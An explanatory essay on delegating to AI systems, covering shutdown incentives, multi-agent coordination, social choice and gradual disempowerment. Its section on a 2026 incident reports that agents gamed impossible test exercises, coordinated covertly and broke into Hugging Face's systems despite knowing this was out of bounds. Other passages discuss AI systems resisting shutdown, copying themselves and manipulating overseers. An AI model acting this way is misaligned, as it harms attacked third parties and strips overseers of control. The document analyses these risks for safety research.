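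Cutting the power to an AI system that runs a city's electrical grid could leave the city dark. Critch and Krueger therefore treat shutdown as one kind of *handoff*, in which a system safely passes its task to people or to another system, as doctors do at the end of a shift. They also warn that a system can be too obedient. If the grid's system lets any one person shut it down, a single mistaken operator could cause many deaths. Requiring two people to agree would make this less likely, but it would slow them down in an emergency.

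A system might also resist shutdown. Critch and Krueger cite work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who showed that a system can have a reason to accept shutdown if it is uncertain what people want. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 20 units of harm. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. If the operator can tell whether the plan is harmful and stop it if so, letting the operator decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

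Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −20. If the system is 90 percent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it expects the operator to stop every bad plan but also 30 percent of good ones, letting the operator decide is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. The system then does better by ignoring the operator, so people need a way to control it that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

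### The multiplicity thesis

Critch and Krueger's *multiplicity thesis* holds that soon after people learn to delegate to one powerful AI system, other people will probably have incentives to share control of it, build more like it, or both. They give four reasons.

Outsiders will want a share of control because the system can have such large effects. A company can delay these demands by keeping its system secret. The leading models are not secret, and European and Californian law now requires their developers to explain how they manage the risks. These laws provide oversight rather than shared control, so they only partly support the premise.

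The system's makers may also disagree about how to use it. They might never have discussed this because they weren't confident they would succeed, and the stakes are higher once they do. A small group might stay united, but Critch expects the winners of a race to be large teams, which will probably include dissidents. For example, people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. A split like this can produce a rival system instead of shared control of the first one.

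Makers can also earn money by selling copies of an AI system. An owner who refuses to sell may still have good reasons to run many copies itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI ran that model as many separate agents.

The history of frontier models best supports the last premise, that rivals will replicate a powerful system's abilities. By 2025, twelve companies were developing models that they thought needed a safety framework. Secrecy about methods may slow rivals, but just knowing that an ability is possible helps them.

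All four premises concern incentives, and somebody could act before those incentives have much effect. The first powerful system could stop everyone else from building a rival. Critch grants that this plan is logically valid but thinks it is politically crazy, because it would alienate everyone whose help the system's makers need. If ten laboratories were looking for a safe way to take over the world, he would also worry that one would wrongly think it had succeeded. These are good reasons not to try, but somebody still might. The thesis is safest if rivals can catch up before the first system can take control.

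### Whether to prepare in advance

Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view, in which people who have powerful single/single systems will coordinate their use by ordinary means such as treaties. In 1987, countries signed the Montreal Protocol to ban CFCs, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. Engineers have also agreed on internet standards through a body with no formal hierarchy. But CFCs did their damage slowly, relatively few companies made them, and 14 years is a long time in AI development.

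Pessimists can point to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs interacted badly and American share prices plunged within minutes. A five-second automatic pause in a major futures market helped end the fall. The exchange had built that pause in advance, and nobody could have negotiated it during the crash. Critch and Krueger also mention the First World War, in which generals had machine guns and mustard gas but had not yet worked out tactics for them.

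In one thought experiment, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. This could speed up science and diplomacy, but also pollution and attempts to seize power. The faster half would do almost three years' thinking every day. If the slower half took a year to pass a law, the faster half would have done a thousand years' thinking by the time it passed. Powerful AI systems could have a similar effect on institutions that work at human speed.

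Critch and Krueger don't predict which view will prove correct. They think people should, as a precaution, study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before society becomes unstable enough to need the answers. Critch thinks this work is fairly urgent because companies can't sell a powerful system until it does what customers want, and once it does, it will leave the laboratory and the time for preparation will be over.

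Critch disagrees with the view that researchers should understand single/single delegation first, just as builders should understand their materials before designing a house, though he considers it reasonable. The precautionary view seems right, since it doesn't require a confident forecast, but it doesn't settle how much effort to move from single/single work. Methods that help AI systems coordinate could also make things worse if they leave people out.

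### One principal and several systems

The distinction between one AI system and many is a matter of degree, and it isn't always obvious which a utility has. Critch and Krueger count units as separate if each passes a lot of information between its own sensors, processors and actuators but relatively little to the others. A program that reads every sensor on the grid directly is one system, even if it runs on a hundred processors, whereas a hundred substation controllers that exchange short messages count as separate systems.

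Treating all the controllers as one agent would be simpler but would hide the problem of dividing the work between them. Critch and Krueger suggest a mathematical model called a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*. Each unit sees only part of the situation and chooses its own action, but all receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), which depends on the state of the world *s* and the actions of all *n* units.

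In this model, controllers that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two controllers both detect the same 10-megawatt shortage, and each can switch on a 10-megawatt generator. There is too much power if both do and too little if neither does. If they can't communicate and each decides by tossing a coin, they get it right half the time. They would get it right every time if they followed a rule that the northern generator always goes first, but somebody has to make that rule beforehand.

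Shutting down several systems at once can be dangerous even if shutting down any one of them is safe. For example, it may be safe for any one power station to disconnect itself when its controller malfunctions, but if they all do so at once, the grid fails. Delegation steps that are each safe can therefore be unsafe in combination, which complicates Critch's hope that people can preserve human existence by defining a safe delegation step and repeating it.

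A partial shutdown of AI systems can be worse than none. In Critch and Krueger's example, a pilot can normally take off safely, but not if all the air traffic controllers are on strike. Similarly, if a power utility shuts down the system that watches for overheating lines, it also has to shut down the one that sends power through them. A complete shutdown is hard to guarantee when there are many systems. If 200 systems each shut down on command 99 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all of them shut down is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

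A system might also send a copy of itself to another system before it shuts down, which makes it unclear what would count as shutting it down. Critch and Krueger list these problems without proposing specific research on them. Existing methods for shutting down parts of computer networks mostly assume that the parts follow fixed rules rather than learned behavior.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on a set of hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, in effect as a separate single/single delegation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging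 Face.

Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible because of unintended flaws, so they looked for a way to make the scoring program give them a pass anyway. They soon learned how to produce the right answers, but they believed the program would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn more about how the scoring worked, so that they could get around this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented one.

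The agents also delegated work to each other. One agent, while active, sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the message board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own exercises but give the group useful information. Some of these experiments required more than one agent.

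Agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment, but more than 90 percent of the 533 already established on the message board quickly joined. They reasoned that joining would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program during the period Wijk and colleagues studied, and it is hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents rather than distracted them. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and didn't examine its safeguards. They also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In a shorter summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity, so the incident is mostly evidence about one unusually persistent internal model.

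Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that systems serving one principal might coordinate unexpectedly well, and these agents did. The incident is weaker evidence that individually harmless systems can become dangerous together, because many of the agents were trying to cheat before they found each other. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. A better-aligned agent might have reported that its exercise was impossible.

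The behavior first appeared more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

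### When AI systems delegate

Critch and Krueger's four cases involve people delegating to AI systems. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, also consider AI systems that delegate to each other or to people. For example, ride-hailing software already assigns trips to drivers and sets standards for their work. Tomašev et al. define delegation as transferring authority and responsibility and making somebody accountable for the result, in addition to dividing up a task. On a power grid, one system might have the authority to buy power through another even though nobody has decided who is accountable if it buys too much.

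How much freedom an AI system should have depends partly on whether people can check and undo its work. An electric utility can let a system draft a maintenance schedule, because an engineer can read and change the draft. The utility should set much stricter limits on letting the system cut off power to a neighborhood, because people there may depend on medical equipment.

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the idea of *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. The July incident shows how easily agents can exceed it. The agents sent 70,000 messages in five days. At ten seconds per message, a person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them all. Another AI system could read them faster, but someone would have to check that system too.

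Long chains of delegation are a further danger. Workers who accept an authority carry out many of its instructions without thinking about them, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI agents will do the same. If each agent passes on 95 percent of what the last one meant, about 60 percent remains after ten steps. Tomašev and colleagues recommend building agents that stop to question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm. That would help with misunderstandings, but OpenAI's agents joined the attack even though they had already recognized that it was out of bounds.

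The framework from Tomašev and colleagues is conceptual. *AESP* (2026), which proposes rules for transactions by AI agents, lists the framework's nine requirements, including monitoring, permissions and the ability to reverse a task, and notes that the framework leaves implementation open. An operator could implement part of it by making every agent refuse work unless the agent can trace the request to a person with the authority to make it. Agents that ignore the limits of their own tasks might also ignore this rule, so the operator would have to enforce it from outside, for instance by blocking any message between agents that doesn't include a record tracing the request to such a person.

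## One AI system that serves several principals

An operator can limit an AI system to requests from people authorized to make them, but this doesn't settle what the system should do when two of those people want different things. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of autonomous language-model systems, points out that an agent usually serves its developer, the organization that deploys it, an operator and a user at once. Engineers can't decide on their own whose interests should come first, because that is partly a question of governance.

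A chatbot that handles such conflicts badly will annoy a customer, but the stakes are much higher for the systems Critch and Krueger have in mind. Those systems might distribute a region's electricity or warn governments that somebody is close to building a destructive technology. Governments that can't agree on how to run such a system may each build their own, or go without its protection.

### Why sharing control might make people safer

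Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider two nations that could jointly deploy a very powerful autonomous AI system. If they can't agree on what it should do, each may prefer to build its own, and the race leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. Critch's main motivation for the paper was to start research that could prevent such races. A nation with a say in the first powerful system has less reason to build its own. But a third country outside the agreement has as much reason to race as before, and perhaps more, because its rivals have joined forces.

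Shared control can also limit the risks that any one party takes. Suppose that deploying a system would advance a cause that one company values at 10 units, and that the company would lose 100 units in a global catastrophe. Acting alone, it would accept any chance of catastrophe below 10 percent. Now suppose it shares control equally with a second company that would lose as much in a catastrophe but doesn't care about the cause. The average benefit falls to 5 and the average loss is still 100, so together they should accept a risk of at most 5 percent.

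If both companies care about the cause equally, the limit goes back up to 10 percent. The best partners for this purpose therefore have different ambitions, but those differences also make them harder to bring together. Critch and Krueger add that a committee from several institutions can pool its knowledge, so it is less likely to take a serious risk by accident.

They also warn that collaboration can go wrong. Institutions that depend on each other may fail together, and entanglement between their operations may cause unexpected errors. Members of a joint committee can start to think alike, especially if they see themselves as one large group. Companies that meet to agree on safety could use the meeting to gain power over their competitors or the public, which is why antitrust law restricts such cooperation.

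Responsibility can also become diffuse. Suppose one inspector working alone would check a safety report carefully 90 percent of the time. If five inspectors share the job and each relies on the others, each might check it carefully only 30 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them does so is then 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, so five inspectors do worse than one.

### Adding up what people want

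People who share a system need a rule for choosing between plans that favor different parties. A reasonable minimum is that the plan be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the parties agree about what each plan would probably lead to, a Pareto optimal plan is one that maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities:

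*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

Here *U*₁ and *U*₂ measure how good the result is for each party, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are fixed and add up to 1.

Suppose two cities share an AI system that allocates electricity. Plan X is worth 10 to the northern city and 2 to the southern one, while plan Y is worth 5 and 6. With equal weights, X scores 6 and Y scores 5.5, so the system chooses X. If the southern city has 60 percent of the weight, X scores 5.2 and Y scores 5.6, so it chooses Y. Both plans are Pareto optimal, because switching from either to the other hurts one of the cities. The cities therefore still have to choose the weights, the hardest part of the negotiation, because Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify them. They also have to agree on a common scale, or one of them could get its way by multiplying all its numbers by ten.

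The weights depend partly on what each party could do by itself. If the southern city could build its own system worth 4 to it, it would leave under plan X, so the northern city has to accept less than about 44 percent of the weight to keep the southern city in. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests analyzing such departures with cooperative game theory, which studies when groups hold together. With powerful AI, the party that can most credibly threaten to build its own system gets the best terms, and that party may be the most reckless developer.

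### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result assumes shared beliefs, which rival companies and governments often don't have. Critch and Russell show why this matters with an example about a cake. Alice and Bob have a robot that will give the whole cake to one of them or split it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green.

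Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. They could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice and Bob would then each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan, which is a bet on the color. A robot that sees the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out the plan. Whatever the color, it splits the cake if the weights are close to equal and gives it all to the same person if they are far apart.

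Critch and Russell prove that a plan which is Pareto optimal by each party's own lights has to do two things. It must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It must also shift weight toward whoever predicted the system's observations better. If party *j* has weight *w*ⱼ and gave the observed event a probability of *P*ⱼ, its new weight is

*w*ⱼ*P*ⱼ / (*w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂)

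This has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but it updates how much each party's interests count. If both parties gave the event the same probability, the weights stay the same. Harsanyi's rule is the special case in which the weights never change. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) introduced the recursion.

Suppose two nations start with equal weights. The first gives a new kind of reactor a 90 percent chance of working, the second gives it a 20 percent chance, and the reactor works. Multiplying each nation's weight by its probability gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the first and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the second. Dividing each by their total of 0.55 gives new weights of about 82 percent and 18 percent. If the same thing happened again with the same predictions, the first nation's weight would rise to about 95 percent.

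If the reactor had failed, the second nation would have had about 89 percent of the weight. So before the test, each nation expects to end up with about 75 percent on average, given its own beliefs. These expectations can't both be right, but they explain why both nations would sign.

### Whether the losing party would keep the agreement

The second nation may feel differently once it has lost most of its influence. It could reasonably say that it was only unlucky, since events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five. Its citizens might also object that their interests should count as much as before, even if their government made a bad forecast. Critch and Russell say that explicit bets could make negotiations more successful if the parties are still willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. They leave for future work the case in which the parties keep some control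 over the system after creating it.

That case matters most in practice. A nation that can withdraw its data centers or build a rival system may do so as soon as the bet goes against it, which would restart the race. The agreement would be easier to enforce if nobody could switch the system off, but Critch and Krueger say that overseers should be able to shut down or override a powerful system in at least some circumstances.

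The parties could limit their losses by agreeing that nobody's weight may fall below, say, 40 percent. In the cake example, this floor would remove all the benefit of betting. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, giving Alice the whole cake scores 18, while splitting it scores 20, so the robot always splits it. For a system whose failure could endanger humanity, a stable agreement is probably worth more than the gains from betting.

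The parties may also be able to reduce their disagreement before anyone builds the system. The theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and don't want to change their own any further. Critch and Krueger cite Scott Aaronson's work on ideal reasoners who start with the same assumptions but see different evidence. Such reasoners can bring their estimates within a margin ε of each other by exchanging roughly 1/ε² bits of information, or on the order of 100 bits for a margin of 0.1. People are not ideal reasoners, and governments keep secrets, but a mediator trusted by both sides might still help. A mediator could even help two teams agree on which of them would probably win a race, so that they could merge and give that team somewhat more influence.

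In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that shifts its weights and studied it in a simple environment. This makes the mathematics more concrete but doesn't test whether people would honor the agreement.

### What social choice theory rules out

Weighted sums require everyone to say how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. It is easier to ask people to rank the options, but then there may be no good way to combine the rankings. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, concerns voting rules that meet four conditions when there are at least three options:

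- The rule works for any set of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent group ranking.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.

Arrow proved that the only such rules are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always decide the result.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known voting methods produce different results. The voters could be overseers choosing among three policies for a shared AI system.

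| Overseers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The third method, ranked pairs, compares the options in pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins. Because each method picks a different winner, whoever chooses the method can choose the policy.

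To avoid dictatorship, people usually give up Arrow's third condition, but then adding an irrelevant option can change the result. In another of Conitzer and colleagues' examples, 52 percent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48 percent an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split, 26 percent for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins.

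This problem affects the usual way of training language models, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns from those comparisons to score answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that with unlimited comparisons and no restrictions on the scores, standard reward models rank answers exactly as a Borda count would. They therefore favor answers that most people find acceptable, and adding paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of the others. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone still has to decide how to judge similarity.

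Real reward models can do worse because they score every answer with the same limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. If two answers each win half the time, people may be indifferent, or they may be split into two camps with strong, opposite views. These cases look the same if each rater makes only one comparison, but under certain conditions two comparisons per rater are enough to distinguish them. The difference matters when people share control, because a strongly opposed camp is much more likely to leave.

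Halpern and colleagues also describe methods that can choose at random when majority preferences form a cycle. One of these, the *maximal lottery*, sets the probabilities so that no alternative would beat it on average in a majority comparison. For the 23 overseers, it would choose B about 64 percent of the time, A 27 percent and C 9 percent. Random choice seems fine for a chatbot that answers a similar question thousands of times, but it is much harder to accept for a decision people can make only once, such as whether to deploy a system they can't recall.

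These difficulties matter less for survival than for most other goals, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. If all 23 overseers rank extinction last, even a simple voting rule will put it last. But the difficulties remain if they disagree about which policies risk extinction or how much risk is worth taking.

### Why people might mislead a shared system

All of these methods assume that people report their preferences honestly. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people who rate an answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Two of them rate it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3, so the average is 5. If the third person says 0 instead, the average falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they wanted. The median would prevent this, since the median is 6 either way. But the median works only for choices along a single scale, and it ignores how strongly the third person objects.

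*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem when an AI system learns from what people do. In an *assistance game*, a robot tries to help a person but is initially unsure what the person wants. If there is only one person, both players have the same goal, so the person benefits from showing the robot what they want. When the robot helps several people, it tries to maximize their total benefit while each person cares only about their own, so a person may benefit from exaggerating their preferences.

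An impossibility result based on a theorem by Allan Gibbard applies when people care little enough about their demonstrations compared with what the robot does later. In that case, any deterministic method that never rewards strategic behavior must either let one person decide or restrict the robot to two possible outcomes. In a simulation on a small grid, a person whose preferences overlapped with another's did best by behaving naturally, but did better by giving a misleading demonstration when their preferences had nothing in common.

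A later paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows that for a common family of learning methods, a computer can quickly find the most effective misleading demonstration, so we can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to stop manipulators. The paper mentions Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which learned from its conversations. In less than 24 hours, a group of pranksters trained it to make racist comments by sending it a very large number of extreme messages.

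One solution is for the robot to learn from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them. Suppose people's rewards are whole numbers, the robot's behavior is worth at most 10 to each person, and people care 11 times as much about the direct results of their own actions. A person who acts dishonestly loses at least 11 and gains at most 10, so honesty is always better for them. Weaker consequences also reduce manipulation. In a vote between three options by three people, the share of possible preferences that allowed manipulation fell from one third to one ninth when people cared equally about their own action and the robot's.

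Watching people do housework is a good way for a robot to learn how they like to divide it. Learning by observation is much less useful for a powerful AI system that serves governments, because what the system does later could matter far more to a government than its own actions while the system observes it. Governments would therefore have the strongest reasons to mislead the system when a mistake would be worst.

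Even honest people who have agreed on a set of priorities need a system that will follow those priorities. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on tasks with several simulated users. In one task, the model has to follow the person with more authority when instructions conflict, such as when a chief executive tells it to halt a project and an engineer tells it to continue. In another, it has to give salary information only to people allowed to see it. The leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on.

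Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to training, which usually presents all instructions as coming from one user. The rules in these tests were explicit, so the models didn't have to work out a fair compromise. A treaty that set precise weights for each government would be of little use if the shared system couldn't apply them consistently.

### Who may order a shutdown

People need a way to stop a shared system if they find that it isn't following their instructions. Critch and Krueger mention two extreme rules, one that lets any party shut the system down and one that requires all of them to agree. Choosing a rule means balancing the risk of missing real dangers against the risk of stopping a system that was working properly.

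Suppose each of five overseers has a 30 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 2 percent chance of raising a false alarm when there is none. If they judge independently, the single-vote rule misses a real danger only if all five miss it, and the chance of that is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent. But when there is no danger, the rule stops the system if anyone raises a false alarm, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. In the last two columns of the table, all the overseers rely on the same report one time in five and then vote the same way, with one person's error rates.

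| Votes needed | Misses a danger (independent) | Stops wrongly (independent) | Misses a danger (partly shared judgment) | Stops wrongly (partly shared judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 9.6% | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| Two | 3.1% | 0.4% | 8.5% | 0.7% |
| Three (majority) | 16% | Under 0.01% | 19% | 0.4% |
| Five (unanimity) | 83% | Almost never | 73% | 0.4% |

Unanimity is a bad rule for stopping a dangerous system, since it fails most of the time even though each overseer is fairly good at noticing danger. Choosing between requiring one vote and requiring two is harder. Suppose the overseers vote every week and judge independently. The single-vote rule would cause about five unnecessary shutdowns a year, and the two-vote rule about one every five years. If there is a real danger in 1 week out of 1,000, the single-vote rule is better only if missing a danger is more than about 3,250 times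 as bad as an unnecessary shutdown.

Preventing extinction would easily justify stopping a shared AI system. But Critch and Krueger warn that if the parties stop a system too often, it may no longer be worth sharing, and they may go back to building their own. A shutdown can also kill people if hospitals or food supplies depend on the system.

Shared judgment hurts the single-vote rule most. Its chance of missing a danger rises about 25-fold, because the rule works well only when five people rarely make the same mistake. Adding more overseers can't bring the chance of a miss below 6 percent, since in a fifth of cases they would all still rely on the same report. If they always judged alike, every rule would miss 30 percent of dangers and stop the system wrongly 2 percent of the time, and five overseers would be no better than one. The AI system could easily cause such shared mistakes if all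 the overseers rely on records that it produces. Giving them separate sources of evidence would therefore help more than adding people who read the same reports.

Another option is to let any overseer order a short pause and require a majority to extend it. This is useful only if people learn something during the pause. Suppose an investigation cuts each overseer's chance of missing a danger from 30 to 10 percent. If their judgments are independent, the procedure would miss only about 1 percent of dangers, and long unnecessary shutdowns would be very rare. Short pauses would still be common, so people or another system would need to be ready to take over the work at short notice.

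The overseers also need to be able to talk without the system finding out. Critch and Krueger describe a committee member who suspects the system is dangerous but hesitates to propose a shutdown. If the others reject the proposal and the system learns of it, the system might make itself harder to stop. A single-vote rule helps because the member doesn't have to persuade anyone first. Yet a system that serves a committee well may need to predict how its members will deliberate, and that ability would also help it manipulate them.

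Two institutions that don't trust each other could each give the other some control over how it uses a technology. The simplest method is to require passwords from both before the system will run. If they have to renew the passwords regularly, either can stop the system by refusing. But either could also use this power for blackmail, especially once society depends on the system. Critch and Krueger therefore recommend giving the power only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and taking it away from any that abuse it. Somebody would have to decide when an institution had abused it, and an institution could lose the power just as it was about to order a justified shutdown.

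The basic arrangements for an off switch that covers AI systems in many countries are unsettled. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions which institution should be in charge, when it should use the switch, and how to keep hackers or a misaligned AI from using it to shut down other systems. Another is how far AI could spread before an off switch became infeasible. Even if five governments agreed on a good voting rule, they might be unable to stop a model that thousands of people had already copied onto their own computers.

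## Many principals, many AI systems and the design of social systems

When thousands of people run their own copies of a model, no committee oversees them all, and the outcome depends on how the copies interact with each other and with other AI systems. This is called multi/multi delegation. Many AI systems might together be prepotent even though people could easily stop any one of them, and tests of a single model would miss this possibility.

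The definition allows for this, because competing systems can count together as one. Suppose that automated companies run well-guarded mines and factories, and that a united humanity could close at most 100 of them a year. Each year, the remaining companies start enough new ones to increase the total by 15 percent. If there are 500 companies when people decide to act, 400 survive the first year and grow to 460, and people close the last of them in the eighth year. If there are 1,000, the 900 survivors grow to 1,035, and the total keeps rising each year despite the closures.

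The tipping point in this example is about 767 companies. The company that takes the total past it may be small and harmless, and an inspector would find nothing unusual about it. To see the danger, someone would have to count all the companies and estimate how quickly people could close them.

### The machine economy

Critch and Krueger describe how such a network might develop. Companies replace workers with AI systems because it is cheaper, until machines carry out most trade and even most consumption. Many people would find this bleak, but it doesn't yet threaten human survival. Then some idealists set up *autonomous corporations*, which run without people, to make finance or manufacturing more efficient or transparent. Human institutions can't compete with them. Other autonomous corporations start mining, drilling for oil and cutting timber, and sell the raw materials to the manufacturers.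 Eventually the corporations can maintain and expand the whole economy by trading among themselves.

People then have nothing to bargain with. Workers can strike and customers can stop buying, but neither matters to a corporation with robot workers and other corporations as customers. Suppose the families who eat the crops from a field can pay its owner $2,000 a year, and an autonomous corporation offers $5,000 to cover it with solar panels. Today, the families might get jobs at the solar company and buy food elsewhere, but in the machine economy there are no jobs, and other corporations are bidding for the other fields too.

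Critch and Krueger think the corporations could together be prepotent. By their fragility argument, the corporations' pollution and use of resources would then probably endanger people. People might survive, though not through anything they produced, if the leading corporations agreed to provide something like welfare payments and environmental protection. Nobody would be responsible for arranging this, since nobody would have deployed the machine economy as a whole.

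However, people who have lost their economic leverage may still have votes, courts and armies, and a government can tax or seize a corporation's mine. The corporations become unstoppable only if they can also resist force, or if people can't live without them.

People may also become less able to take over from the machines. Critch and Krueger use *human enfeeblement* to mean people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI systems. They worry that weakened individuals and institutions would mismanage dangerous technologies left by earlier generations. In the example of the automated companies, if people forget so much about mines and power stations that they can close only 50 companies a year, the tipping point falls from about 767 companies to 383.

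Critch and Krueger suggest monitoring attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health to catch any decline early. Finding the cause of a decline would be harder, because most existing research on the internet and health is observational rather than experimental. If heavy users of a technology have short attention spans, the technology may have shortened them, or it may appeal to people who were already easily distracted.

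### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) turned the machine economy into a more detailed story called the *production web*. It resembles the story he later told with Russell, in which companies automate until nobody can shut them down, but it explains more fully why the usual safeguards fail. Banks are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies and leave no paper trail for auditors. Antitrust law is little help because its test is harm to consumers, and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods.

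Critch tells the story several times, changing details such as whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first. In another version, banks automate to keep up and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business until the strict ones give in or fall behind. Every version ends with the companies using up something that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water or oxygen.

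He calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome whoever carries out each step. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, they soon catch up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to divert that friend alone. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the concept, says it applies where the structure of a market explains more than the choices of particular firms. He would ask, for instance, whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies have captured their regulators.

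Competition keeps the production web going. If one company slows down to keep people in charge, faster companies take its customers, so aligning or closing a single company may achieve little. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as giving each AI system strong preferences against harming people.

A commenter on the post thought the story portrayed the economy as too efficient. Large companies can survive for years with wasteful methods, and customers may turn against companies that replace their staff. Both could delay the process a great deal but might not prevent it, because the web only has to include enough companies to supply each other with everything they use.

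Critch also describes a *flash war*, which could be over before anyone had time to make peace. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each promises to answer any attack by annihilating the other. One system malfunctions and sets off the war. Leaving the final decision to people may not help if the system gives them false information and they have orders to retaliate. The risk grows with the number of countries. If each system has a 0.1 percent chance of a fatal false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 10 percent for two countries and 39 percent for ten. More accurate detectors would reduce the risk, and so would persuading the countries to stop threatening each other with annihilation.

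### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Krueger (2025), extend this reasoning from the economy to culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. In the United States, pay for labor has made up around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers. If AI systems took over all these roles, people would lose the influence they have from being needed, which they may never have noticed.

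Governments that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and therefore depend less on them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could be in a similar position, and its automated police would not refuse orders.

People might lose influence while getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold and people's total income doubled, they would live better, but their share of the economy would fall to a fifth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get even basic necessities, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Wages may be a poor warning sign. In one of Kulveit and colleagues' simplified models, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones.

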